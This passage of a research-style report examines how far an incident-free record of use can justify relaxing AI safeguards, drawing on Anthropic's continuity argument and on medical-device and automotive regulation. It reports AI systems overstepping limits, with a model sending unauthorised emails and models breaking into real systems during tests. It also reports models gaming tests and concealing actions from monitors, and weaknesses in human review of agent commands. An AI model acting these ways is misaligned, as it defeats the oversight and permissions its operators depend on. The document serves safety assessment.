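3 × (the largest value of w/n among all types of task)

| Biology's share of future requests | Upper limit on the overall incident rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, as in the record | 0.3 per million |
| 1% | 3 per million |
| 10% | 30 per million |
| 50% | 150 per million |

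If half of all requests are in biology, the developer would need about 5 million clean biology requests to get back to the old limit. For a type of task nobody has tried, n is zero and the record provides no limit.

The result depends on how the assessor divides up the tasks. A broad category such as "coding" might include both hobby websites and control software for a power station, so it can hide a shift between the two. Narrower categories leave few uses in each. The assessor has to decide which differences between tasks could affect the harm in question.

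### How use drifts

Distribution drift is a change in the operational profile over time. Seegmiller and Preum studied it in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), using a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. They trained small models on requests from one period, user group or region, and tested them on requests from another. They then used another AI model to judge each model's answers against those of the same base model trained on requests that matched the test.

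The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the requests came from a different group of users. But a model can lose a comparison by giving a slightly worse answer, so the 73% doesn't mean that harmful answers became more common. On a measure where 0 means no overlap between two sets of requests and 1 means they are alike, requests from different periods scored 0.54 on average and requests from different regions 0.05. Launching a product in a new country may therefore change how it is used more than keeping it in the old one for several months.

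Results also go out of date when the model stays the same. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), Thomas, Block and Goldblum tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on tasks from different years. On later tasks, both got worse at predicting which papers a scientific article would cite, but better at answering questions about the news. On a coding benchmark, the error in predicting a model's score for the next month more than doubled when the predictions used test results that were twelve months old instead of one. This is a reason to give recent use more weight. But if a system has had a year of steady use with no incidents, counting only the last month makes the upper limit on its incident rate twelve times as high.

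New tools and permissions can let a system fail in ways that its old record could not have shown. In tests, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally sent emails without authorisation to finish a task. A model that can only draft emails cannot do this, so even a long record of drafting doesn't show how it would behave if it could send them. Longer tasks have a similar effect. If an agent's errors build up over hundreds of steps, even a million ten-step tasks will not reveal the resulting failures.

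The model can also change without its users' knowledge. Many companies build products on a model that another firm maintains, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the firm may update it without notice. The company's record then combines the results of two different systems. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes keeping a reference sample of the model's answers under fixed conditions and measuring how far later answers depart from it. One possible measure is the total variation distance:

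½ × (sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each kind of answer)

If a model used to refuse 90% of a set of requests and now refuses 80%, the distance is 0.1. But if a dangerous answer becomes a thousand times more common, rising from one in a billion to one in a million, the distance is only about 0.000001, which is too small to detect in any practical sample. Measuring the distance can therefore show that the old record no longer applies, if the distance is large, but it can't show that the record still applies.

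Attackers change their behaviour in response to safeguards. Six months without a successful attack is evidence about the methods they tried in those months. If one of them then publishes a working method, thousands of people can copy it within days. Expanding use in stages does not solve this problem, because it also relies on later use resembling early use.

### Safe models and working safeguards

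A filter, a monitor or a human reviewer is part of the system that produced the record. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of a model's harmful answers, and the product completes 10 million requests without an incident. The limit for the filtered product is 3 in 10 million. If f is the share of harmful answers that the filter blocks, the limit for the model without it is

3 / [n × (1 − f)]

or 3 in 100,000, a hundred times higher. With a perfect filter, f would be 1 and the record would put no limit at all on how often the model produces harmful answers. The better the filter works, the less a quiet record reveals about the model without it.

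An incident-free record can also weaken a safeguard, even if nobody decides to relax it. When Anthropic's staff use its coding agent, Claude Code, they usually have to approve any command that is not on their list of permitted ones. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It thought this was probably because users become less careful when almost no command they review turns out to be malicious. Most users also let the agent make code changes without asking. In the later months of such a record, the system may therefore have had less supervision than in the earlier months.

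To learn what would happen without a filter, a developer can start by reviewing the answers the filter blocked. If reviewers find hundreds of seriously harmful ones, the filter is at least part of the reason for the low number of recorded incidents. If they find none, the evidence is less clear, because some people may not have asked for help that they expected the filter to block.

A limited trial provides more direct evidence. The developer switches the filter off for a small random group of accounts, keeps it on for a comparison group, and reviews both over the same period. The comparison group lets the developer separate the effect of removing the filter from changes that would have happened anyway. If the model causes one incident per 10,000 uses without the filter, 30,000 trial uses have a 95% chance of including at least one. If none occurs, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate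 without the filter is one in 10,000, even if the developer also has a billion incident-free uses with the filter on.

The developer should randomly select accounts, rather than individual requests, to go unfiltered. If a random 1% of requests went unfiltered, someone who repeated a request 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one unfiltered answer.

Developers should not run such a trial when a single failure could be catastrophic. Direct testing is a safer source of evidence for decisions like relaxing biology safeguards, which Anthropic has done for Claude Fable 5. Testers try to obtain harmful help from the unfiltered model under controlled conditions, and experts judge how useful the answers would be.

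Such tests need secure containment. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during evaluations that the company was deliberately running without the models' cybersecurity safeguards. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. It was also running without the safeguards, but this time the testers had intentionally given it internet access. These incidents show how the models can behave without safeguards. An incident-free record with safeguards could not have provided this evidence. The incidents do not give a rate for ordinary use, because the models were taking cybersecurity tests.

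Anthropic's contractor platforms were an accidental trial of operating without biological-weapons filters, and Anthropic later searched for misuse and found none that was clearly concerning. This is weak evidence about what would happen if Anthropic removed the filters for everyone, because contractors paid to rate answers differ greatly from the general public.

### Carrying evidence from one situation to another

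Reliability researchers have looked for a middle course between discarding the whole record after a change, which wastes evidence, and counting all of it, which assumes that the change made no difference. They call the old situation A and the new one B, and ask the assessor for a probability, φ, that B is no worse than A. They then use conservative inference to find the lowest confidence in B that fits the assessor's beliefs and the record.

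In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao apply this to a driverless car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the total in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, so they set φ at 90%. The assessor is initially 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in either season, and wants to claim that in summer it fails in at most one in 1,000.

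After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence is 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios as well. The 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario adds less. This case is favourable because the same car is driven on the same roads in easier conditions. The paper leaves changes to the car's software for future work. Many changes in the use of AI involve harder tasks and wider permissions, and an assessor could not honestly set φ at 90% for those.

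If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, every clean use of A counts as evidence about B. Zhao and colleagues found that 99% confidence can also make testing in a second city unnecessary, given a suitable record from the first. But if the first city's record is very long, the remaining 1% of doubt grows until it dominates the result.

A clean record for A can reduce confidence in B. For example, an assessor might see a 90% chance that both systems fail once in a million uses, and a 10% chance that A never fails while B fails once in a thousand. The assessor is therefore 90% confident that B is no worse than A. After a million clean uses of A, confidence that B fails no more than once in a million falls to 77%. After 3 million, it is 31%. This happens because the clean record makes it more likely that A never fails, and the assessor believes that if A never fails, B fails once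 in a thousand uses.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe a worst-case calculation in which confidence in B peaks after about 500 million clean uses of A and then declines. They avoid the decline with a stronger assumption, unconditional improvement, which says that B is no worse than A with probability φ, however good A is. This is reasonable if B is A with an independent safety monitor added, because B should then fail only where A would also have failed.

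Adding a filter to an unchanged AI model comes close to meeting this condition. Replacing the model does not, even if the new one is better on average, because it may fail on tasks the old one handled well. Removing a filter reverses the relationship, since the unfiltered model can produce all the harmful answers that got through the filter as well as those it used to stop.

Under unconditional improvement, even an endless clean record for A leaves the guaranteed confidence in B at φ until B has its own record. Confidence in B then rises according to the earlier formula of Zhao and colleagues, with φ replacing the prior confidence θ. If φ is 95%, the strict target ε is one in ten million and the limit p is one in a million, confidence in B starts at 95% and reaches 97.9% after a million clean uses of B. To raise it further, the developer needs experience with B or better reasons to think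 B is no worse.

### When the previous version was safe

AI developers usually make this inference less formally. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. In their example, people used the two previous versions of a language model safely for more than a year. The updated version does at least as well on safety benchmarks, so its developer infers that it is safe too. Lee and colleagues classify this as induction, which depends on how representative the tests were and cannot guarantee future behaviour.

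Two safe versions are also a small sample, however many people used them. If each version counts as one independent trial of the developer's training process, two successes rule out only failure rates above 78% per version. Close similarity between the versions can justify more confidence, but the developer then has to show that they are similar in the ways that affect safety.

Lee and colleagues also describe a diagnostic tool that copies the core features of one hospitals have used safely for two years and differs only in its interface. They warn that analogies between systems weaken as the systems diverge, and elsewhere they stress that a model's behaviour depends on its tools and its users' workflow. A new interface could therefore matter if it led doctors to check fewer answers. Regulators have also relied on similarity when assessing physical products, including hip implants that later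 proved harmful.

For updates, Lee and colleagues suggest showing that the new version is not statistically significantly worse than the old one. This is a weak standard when failures are rare. If the old version had no failures in 1,000 tests and the new one had three, the difference would not be significant, because when two equally safe versions have three failures between them, all three will be in the new version about one time in eight. A better standard, which they recommend for other comparisons, is evidence that any worsening is smaller than a stated margin. At most 10% of the studies they reviewed linked their safety claims to monitoring and governance after release.

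### Anthropic's continuity argument

The continuity argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report is a more detailed version of this inference. It concerns coherent misaligned goals, which are harmful goals that a model pursues consistently across many kinds of task while trying to avoid discovery. Opus 4.5 and earlier models were widely used and showed no warning signs of such goals. Anthropic infers that its training process tends to produce models without them, and that Opus 4.6, which is similar to those earlier models, is very unlikely to have them.

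Anthropic gives evidence that it would probably have noticed any warning signs. For more than 90% of its employees, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of Claude Code's edits and commands. In one test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 staged attacks. Anthropic also estimates that outsiders' efforts to find serious misalignment in its models are equivalent to the work of dozens of full-time researchers. When testers tried to make Opus 4.5 scheme, it was poor at doing so subtly.

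Anthropic also thinks the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor were too small to make a dramatic difference in the model's goals likely. Testing would probably have revealed a smaller difference, such as partly coherent goals.

The inference about the training process is weaker than the amount of use suggests. Anthropic lists 17 Claude models released before Opus 4.6. If they were 17 independent trials of one unchanging process, their clean records would rule out only failure rates above about 16% per model. The early models are also much less capable than the recent ones. The argument therefore depends mostly on the close similarity between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

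Anthropic also uses the same experience to check its tests. It found no major safety-relevant difference between how its earlier models behaved in testing and in ordinary use. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the underlying problem, and this had generally shown up before release. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behaved well only under test, it would have expected to see a difference after release. This may be the better use of the record, because Anthropic can run the tests again on each new model and doesn't have to assume that the new model has the same goals as the old one. A much more capable model might still recognise or evade tests that worked on its predecessors.

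Anthropic itself says the argument cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. Even if two models have the same abilities and training methods, someone could tamper with the second model's training data, and the first model's record would not show it. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model might wait for months without doing anything suspicious. Its case for ruling out harmful behaviour that appears only in narrow situations is weaker, because it depends on which situations its staff tested.

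### How much to discount the old record

Suppose the record of an earlier model has lowered the probability that it has dangerous goals from 10% to 1%. An assessor is 90% sure that the result carries over to its successor, and otherwise would return to 10%. The estimate for the successor is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

More than half of this estimate comes from doubt about whether the two models are similar. Even if the record showed that the old model was completely safe, the estimate for its successor could not fall below 1%. If the assessor is only 50% sure that the models are similar, the original estimate rises to 5.5%. The prior for a more capable successor may also need to be above 10%.

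Anthropic applied this kind of discount in April 2026 because Claude Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models. It still counted the argument as some evidence, because it saw enough continuity in the parts of model development most relevant to a model's goals.

Other support for the argument had weakened too. Anthropic had tried to train misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But Mythos Preview was much more capable than the models in those experiments, which limited how far the findings applied. In February, Anthropic had known of no apparent attempt by Opus 4.6 to hide its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning, but earlier versions of Mythos Preview had actively concealed their actions in rare cases.

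Anthropic did not give a number for the discount, so readers cannot tell whether it was closer to the 90% or the 50% in the example. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already raised a similar problem with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks. METR agreed with the claim but found it unclear how much the claim rested on formal evaluations, informal early tests or the continuity argument. It called this a minor issue and asked Anthropic to identify the evidence that would change the conclusion if it proved wrong. It also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers, to make claims of "no concerning incidents" more convincing.

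When a new model arrives, it matters more how much each kind of evidence counts toward the rating. A large jump in ability removes much of the support for a low rating that depends mainly on continuity with earlier models, but it matters to a rating that depends mainly on fresh tests only as far as it affects those tests.

A developer can limit this problem by stating in advance which later models an assessment covers. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) left out most of Opus 4's post-release record to make the analysis easier to apply to similar models. It found that Claude Opus 4.1 met the report's conditions but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February 2026 report's claims apply to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and therefore not to Mythos Preview.

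Outsiders have trouble checking whether two models are similar enough. Anthropic withheld some details of how Opus 4.6 differs from Opus 4.5 to protect its intellectual property. For the 2025 review, it gave METR a confidential estimate of the increase in effective training compute from an earlier model to Opus 4, but METR could not directly verify it. METR thought it reasonable to keep such details from competitors. Still, an assessor who cannot see them has less reason to believe the models are alike, and should give the older model's record less weight than the developer does.

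## What medical device regulation requires before it relaxes

Medical regulators have long had to decide how far one product's record applies to a similar product. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, give toothbrushes as an example of class I, infusion pumps of class II and metal-on-metal hip implants of class III. Manufacturers of class III devices are meant to obtain premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Most other devices that need a review go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

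Regulators can later relax these controls by moving a type of device to a lower class, allowing a use they had warned against, or removing a warning. Some of the evidence for such decisions comes from post-market surveillance, the organised collection of safety data on a product after it goes on sale.

### How harms reach the regulator

In the United States, surveillance of medical devices starts with incident reports. The duties below come from *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

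| Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the problem needs remedial action |
| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries, to the FDA and the manufacturer; malfunctions, to the manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospitals and similar facilities | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
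| Individual doctors, patients and families | Whatever they choose | None |

This system is passive, so it records a harm only if someone notices it, connects it with the device and takes the time to report it. If people complete each step half the time, only one harm in eight enters the record. The FDA also often doesn't know how many times doctors have used a device. It receives several hundred thousand device reports a year, but says in its *Updated Assessment of The Use of Laparoscopic Power Morcellators to Treat Uterine Fibroids* (2017) that it cannot calculate the rate of an event from them, because of possible under-reporting and missing information about use.

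The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires more routine analysis. Manufacturers have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious threats to public health. They also have to report a significant rise in less serious incidents. For devices of moderate or high risk, they have to write safety reports every year for the riskier classes and at least every two years for the rest. These reports include sales figures, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it, so an assessor has at least a rough denominator for calculating incident rates. The regulation also expects manufacturers to keep collecting clinical data unless they can justify not doing so.

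### Two decades without a cancer report

A power morcellator has a spinning blade that cuts tissue into pieces small enough to remove through a small incision. The FDA cleared the first one in 1991. Surgeons used them to remove the uterus or just fibroids, which are noncancerous growths in the uterus. But a few women who seem to have fibroids actually have a uterine sarcoma, a cancer that is hard to identify before surgery, and the blade can spread it through the abdomen.

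The FDA knew from the start that morcellators could scatter tissue. It considered the danger low because doctors thought hidden sarcomas were rare, with published estimates from 1 in 1,000 women to 1 in 10,000. It received its first reports of morcellators spreading cancer only in December 2013, when the news media also began covering one patient's case.

Four months later, the FDA estimated from nine studies that about 1 in 350 women who had surgery for fibroids had a hidden sarcoma. It found the studies in a search of literature from 1980 to 2011. The evidence for a much higher estimate therefore existed before the first incident report, but nobody at the agency had compiled it.

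The 1 in 350 figure is the chance that a patient has the cancer, so the chance that a morcellator spreads it can be no higher. It implies about 29 hidden sarcomas in every 10,000 operations, compared with one in 10,000 at the rate some patients had heard. A surgeon who had done 100 such operations would still have had a 75% chance of never seeing a case, so personal experience could not have corrected the estimate.

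Doctors who saw a case had little reason to report it. Officials at two hospitals and a physicians' group told GAO that, before November 2014, doctors would probably not have considered the spread of a hidden cancer a reportable event, because the morcellator had cut and removed tissue as intended. Hospitals and similar facilities had submitted fewer than 2% of the 285 reports the FDA had identified by September 2016. The agency began inspecting hospitals in December 2015, including five where it knew of such cases, and found significant breaches of the reporting rules at all five.

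Only five of the 285 reports concerned operations after the FDA's warning of November 2014, but this does not show that morcellation had become safer. One study found that surgeons had cut their use of morcellators from 13.5% of minimally invasive hysterectomies to under 3%, so far fewer patients were exposed. News coverage and lawsuits had also prompted reports about old cases.

Some professional societies thought the FDA had overreacted. One put the risk of hidden cancer at between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 2,000, and two worried that women would need open surgery, which has larger incisions and a slower recovery. Even 1 in 2,000 is five times the old estimate of 1 in 10,000. The FDA repeated its analysis in 2017 with 23 newer studies and got a range from 1 in 225 to 1 in 580. It now recommends morcellation only for selected women, and only inside a containment system, according to its page on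 *Laparoscopic Power Morcellators*. When it allowed the first such system onto the market in 2016, it required the manufacturer to warn that nobody had clinically proven the system reduced the risk of spreading cancer.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Reports of harm are easier to interpret when a registry lists everyone who received the device. A joint registry records each hip or knee replacement and any revision, meaning a later operation to repair or replace the implant. *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* (Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) reports that all Australian hospitals and surgeons that replace joints take part in the national registry. That registry was the first in the world to flag a problem with the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR), a metal-on-metal hip.

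DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced the ASR hip implant in 2003 in two versions. One resurfaced the joint and preserved more of the patient's bone, while the other, the ASR XL, was a total hip replacement. Both reached the European market because they were similar to existing implants. The FDA never approved the resurfacing version, but it cleared the ASR XL without a clinical study.

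Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ancestry of the ASR XL through 95 devices over more than five decades. Many of these devices had never had a safety assessment from regulators, and a manufacturer may base its case for a new device on one that another company has voluntarily recalled. Small differences can also add up. If each new device has a 98% chance of being as safe as the one before it, the chance that ten successive steps all preserve safety is only 82%.

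A good record for a similar product did not protect patients either. Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce (2014), in *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, describe an earlier metal-on-metal resurfacing implant, the Birmingham hip, which had needed one revision in 440 cases over an average of 3.3 years. That puts the upper limit on its revision rate at about 1.1%, but the ASR resurfacing implant had a revision rate of 7.5% after three years. Even sound statistics for the Birmingham hip provide no limit for a different design, and the continuity argument for AI models has the same weakness.

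British guidelines allowed for roughly 1% of hip implants to need revision per year, or 3% after three years. A surgeon who had implanted 20 ASRs would have had a 21% chance of seeing no revisions in those three years, and one or two would have looked like bad luck. In a registry of 1,000 ASRs, the expected number of revisions would be 75 instead of the 30 allowed by the guidelines, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

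Even so, the evidence took years to have an effect. The Australian registry reported high revision rates in 2007, and DePuy withdrew the ASR there in 2009, citing "declining demand". The British registry published its 7.5% figure in 2009 but did not report the implant to the regulator until April 2010. DePuy at first advised surgeons to change their technique, and recalled the ASR worldwide only in August 2010. By then about 93,000 patients had received one, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. British data from that year showed that about 13% of ASR XL hips needed revision within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general.

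Wienroth and colleagues blame the regulator and the manufacturer for failing to act on data they already had. A developer or regulator that relaxes a safeguard because monitoring is promised could fail in the same way, unless it decides beforehand which result will require restoring the safeguard and who must act on that result.

Follow-up studies that regulators order after a problem emerges can be slow too. In May 2011 the FDA used its section 522 authority to order all five American manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips to study their patients. In December 2018 it was still describing the results as interim. It had issued a final order on premarket approval for this type of hip in 2016, and no approved metal-on-metal total hip is now on sale in the United States.

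Okafor and colleagues estimate that the Australian registry's benefits have been worth about ten times its costs. The ratio is uncertain because they had to model what would have happened without the registry, but a registry clearly doesn't need to prevent many revision operations to pay for itself.

### Moving a device type to a lower class

In the United States, the FDA can formally move a type of device to a lower class based on new information, either on its own initiative or in response to a petition. It publishes a proposed order, consults an expert panel, considers public comments and then issues a final order.

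To move a type of device from class III to class II, the FDA has to find that "special controls", combined with the rules for all devices, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Special controls can include performance standards, patient registries and particular tests. The agency therefore has to say which risks remain and what will control them without premarket approval. For example, in 2020 it moved certain software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, such as mammograms, to class II. Manufacturers still have to test the software alone and measure how well doctors read images with its help.

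FDA regulations also specify what counts as valid scientific evidence. It includes controlled trials, weaker studies, well-documented case histories and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device, as long as experts can fairly conclude from them that the device is safe and effective. Isolated case reports, random experience and reports without enough detail cannot establish safety, but the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable.

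A poorly documented report can count against a device but never in its favour. This is sensible because one incident is usually far more informative than one success. A long record of use can support reclassification, but someone has to document who used the device and what happened to them, and an empty complaints file shows neither.

### Fifteen hundred scans

The MagnaSafe registry shows how to gather such evidence before relaxing a restriction. For years doctors avoided magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for patients with a pacemaker or an implanted defibrillator, because the scanner might heat the leads, the wires that connect the device to the heart. Manufacturers later designed devices that the FDA approved for scanning under set conditions. But about two million Americans had older devices, and researchers expected at least half of these patients to need a scan at some point.

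Russo, Costa and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Risks Associated with MRI in Patients with a Pacemaker or Defibrillator*, followed 1,000 scans of pacemaker patients and 500 of defibrillator patients at 19 American centres. They chose those numbers in advance. If no device failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.5% for pacemakers and 1% for defibrillators. Staff checked and reprogrammed every device before the scan, monitored the patient during it, and checked the device again afterwards.

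| Outcome | Events | Limit by the rule of three | Published 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death during the scan, pacemaker patients | 0 in 1,000 scans | 0.30% | 0.4% |
| Death during the scan, defibrillator patients | 0 in 500 scans | 0.60% | 0.8% |
| Lead failure, pacemaker patients | 0 in 1,926 leads | 0.16% | 0.2% |
| Pacemaker stops driving the heartbeat, in patients who depend on it | 0 in 280 scans | 1.1% | 1.4% |

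The published limits are higher mainly because Russo and colleagues used two-sided intervals. Some patients had several scans, and one had 11. If the risk depends mostly on the patient and the device, the 818 pacemaker patients are a better count than the 1,000 scans, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.37%.

One defibrillator failed. Staff had left one of its functions on, against the protocol, and could not communicate with it after the scan, so the patient needed an immediate replacement. The manufacturer later examined the device and found it fully functional. Russo and colleagues conclude that no device failed when staff had properly screened the patient and reprogrammed the device. That is accurate, but hospitals will sometimes make the same mistake. Counting this failure, the published upper limit for defibrillators is 1.1%.

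The researchers handled missing data cautiously. Six months after the scan, they had full data for 93% of cases. If a device's settings had changed during the scan and the patient did not return for the six-month check, they counted the change as permanent. An AI developer could similarly assume the worst about customers who leave without explanation, at least to check how much the missing data could affect the results.

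The zero counts alone would not have justified wider use. If a million pacemaker patients had a scan and the true risk of death were at the 0.3% limit, 3,000 would die. But doctors also understood how a scan might cause harm and could look for early signs of it, such as changes in the leads. The alternative was also dangerous, since between 4% and 15% of patients in another registry had major complications when surgeons replaced their devices. For a patient who needed a scan, the relevant comparison was with that operation or with going undiagnosed.

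The study had a narrow scope. It covered only 1.5-tesla scanners and excluded children, patients with abandoned leads, and defibrillator patients who depended on pacing. At the FDA's request, it also left out chest scans, which seemed riskier. Three-quarters of the scans were of the brain or spine.

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, relaxed its rules in steps. At first it did not pay for these scans. In 2011 it called the evidence "promising although not yet convincing" and began to pay for patients who took part in approved studies. In April 2018 it dropped the study requirement, as the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) explain in their decision memo. For devices without FDA approval for scanning, CMS kept most of the safeguards behind the good results: a 1.5-tesla scanner, no abandoned or broken leads, and a checklist much like the MagnaSafe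 protocol, with reprogramming, monitoring and a final check of the device.

CMS did go beyond MagnaSafe by adding a related group of devices that coordinate the heart's chambers and by not excluding chest scans. It had reviewed other studies, some of which included those devices, but MagnaSafe's zero event counts could not support these extensions by themselves. A later study, *Evidence to support magnetic resonance conditional labelling*, followed 970 patients through 1,148 scans, including chest scans, and found no lead failures.

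### Removing a warning from asthma inhalers

Drug regulators can order a randomised trial when a registry would not be enough. Some asthma inhalers contain long-acting beta agonists, which relax the muscles around the airways but increase the risk of death from asthma when used alone. The FDA put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on inhalers containing these drugs, including those that also contained a steroid to reduce inflammation.

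In 2011 the FDA required manufacturers to test whether inhalers that combine a beta agonist with a steroid were dangerous too. *FDA review finds no significant increase in risk of serious asthma outcomes* (2017) describes four trials in which 41,297 patients received either the combination or the steroid alone for six months. The manufacturers had to show that the combination did not double the risk of serious asthma events in adults and adolescents, or raise it 2.7 times in children. All four trials met their limits, and in December 2017 the FDA removed the boxed warning from the combination inhalers but kept it on inhalers that contain only the beta agonist.

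In the three trials with adults and adolescents, 116 of 17,537 patients on the combination had a serious event, compared with 105 of 17,552 on the steroid alone. The estimated risk was 1.10 times as high on the combination, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.44. The trials therefore did not rule out an increase of up to 44%, and the FDA acknowledged that they were not designed to show that there was no increase at all. The FDA also considered that patients on the combination had fewer asthma attacks.

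The boxed warning was about deaths, but almost all the serious events were hospital admissions. Even if nobody on the combination had died, the upper limit on the risk of death over six months would have been about 1.7 per 10,000. The decision relied partly on the assumption that a drug that caused deaths would also cause more admissions. The assumption is plausible for asthma because the same attacks lead to both.

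A drop in reported deaths would have been much weaker evidence than the trials. After a prominent warning, doctors may prescribe a drug less often, give it to healthier patients, or stop reporting a well-known side effect. The trials had a comparison group over the same period and under the same conditions.

### Planned changes to AI-enabled devices

AI software that reads scans or predicts illness is also a medical device, but manufacturers can change it far more often than they can change a hip implant. The FDA handles these changes mainly through predetermined change control plans. Under guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, manufacturers should describe the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one, and the changes' possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

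A company that expects to retrain its software on images from new scanners can state in advance which test images it will use and how accurate the new version must be. The new version can't be marketed unless it passes that test, even if the old version has a good record. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

The rules also limit the kind of drift seen in the ASR's long chain of predecessor devices. Another manufacturer claiming equivalence to a device with such a plan must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan.

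The FDA has been less definite about monitoring. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers plan how to detect changes in performance after release, for example when the mix of patients changes. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use and what should trigger a new evaluation, but the request created no new duties.

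In January 2026 the agency also revised its guidance on software that advises doctors. It said it would not enforce device requirements for some programs that give a single recommendation, when only one is clinically appropriate and the doctor can review the reasons for it. This may spare useful products an unnecessary review. But if manufacturers of such software no longer have to report incidents, a lack of reports will be weaker evidence of safety.

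### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The developer of a general-purpose model could copy much of MagnaSafe's design. To relax a filter that blocks legitimate questions about laboratory chemistry, for example, it could start with 300 vetted laboratories, decide in advance which answers would count as harmful, and have experts review every conversation for six months. If no laboratory received a harmful answer, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be 1% of laboratories. The developer could then relax the filter for similar laboratories under the same supervision. The result would not cover the general public or a more capable later model, and the method would not suit harms so severe that a single case would be unacceptable.

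The experts would have to look for harm even when the model had worked as designed. The morcellators had not malfunctioned, and neither has a model that gives a poisoner accurate instructions. Staff who log only errors and policy violations may never record the most important cases.

Other parts of device regulation depend on the product staying the same. A three-year revision rate takes three years to measure, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. Predetermined change plans help when software has one narrow purpose and testers can check its answers, as with a program that detects tumours. No comparable test covers everything people do with a general-purpose model, and a new version often gains abilities that nobody listed in advance.

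Registries also need identifiable patients. A hospital knows who received a hip implant, and the registry can link that person to a later operation even if another surgeon performs it. Someone who uses a chatbot may have several accounts, switch to a competitor's model or run one at home. The person harmed may never have used any of them. Developers can follow business customers more easily, because these customers have contracts and can agree to report incidents, but their reports would cover only some of the people at risk.

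The patients in MagnaSafe had also given written consent, and they could benefit from the scan themselves. If a developer relaxes a safeguard against weapons misuse, its customers get the benefit, but much of the risk falls on people who have not consented to it.

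## What vehicle safety regulation accepts as a proven record

Road safety has better data than medicine for judging a safety record. Cars have odometers, so exposure is easy to measure, and police write reports on most serious crashes. The car industry also has a written rule for how much past service can replace the normal safety process.

### Proven in use

ISO 26262 is the automotive industry's standard for functional safety, which means avoiding hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often drivers are in situations where it matters, and how well a driver could control it. The rating sets an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development.

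Many useful parts never went through that development. The standard's eighth part, ISO (2018), lets a manufacturer argue instead that a part is "proven in use", meaning that its operating record shows it is safe. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) says a part can qualify through field tests, through service in other car models or other safety-related industries, or as an off-the-shelf product not designed for cars. The paper describes skipping the standard's development process in this way as exceptional. For ASIL D, the recorded incident rate must be below one per billion hours.

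Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains how many hours of service that takes:

service hours = (mean time to failure) × χ² / 2

The mean time to failure is the figure the manufacturer wants to demonstrate, here a billion hours. The value of χ² comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the confidence level and the number of failures seen. With no failures, χ² equals −2 × ln(1 − C) for confidence level C, so the formula becomes

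service hours = −ln(1 − C) × (mean time to failure)

ISO 26262 applies the rule of three but requires only 70% confidence instead of 95%, which reduces the multiplier from 3 to about 1.2. An ASIL D part therefore needs 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars with the part, each running 400 hours a year, would reach that total in three years.

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard that ISO 26262 adapts, uses 95% or 99%. The table shows how parts of different quality would fare at 70% and 95%.

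| True failure rate of the part | Chance of a clean 1.2 billion hours (70% confidence) | Chance of a clean 3 billion hours (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the limit | 89% | 74% |
| Half the limit | 55% | 22% |
| At the limit | 30% | 5% |
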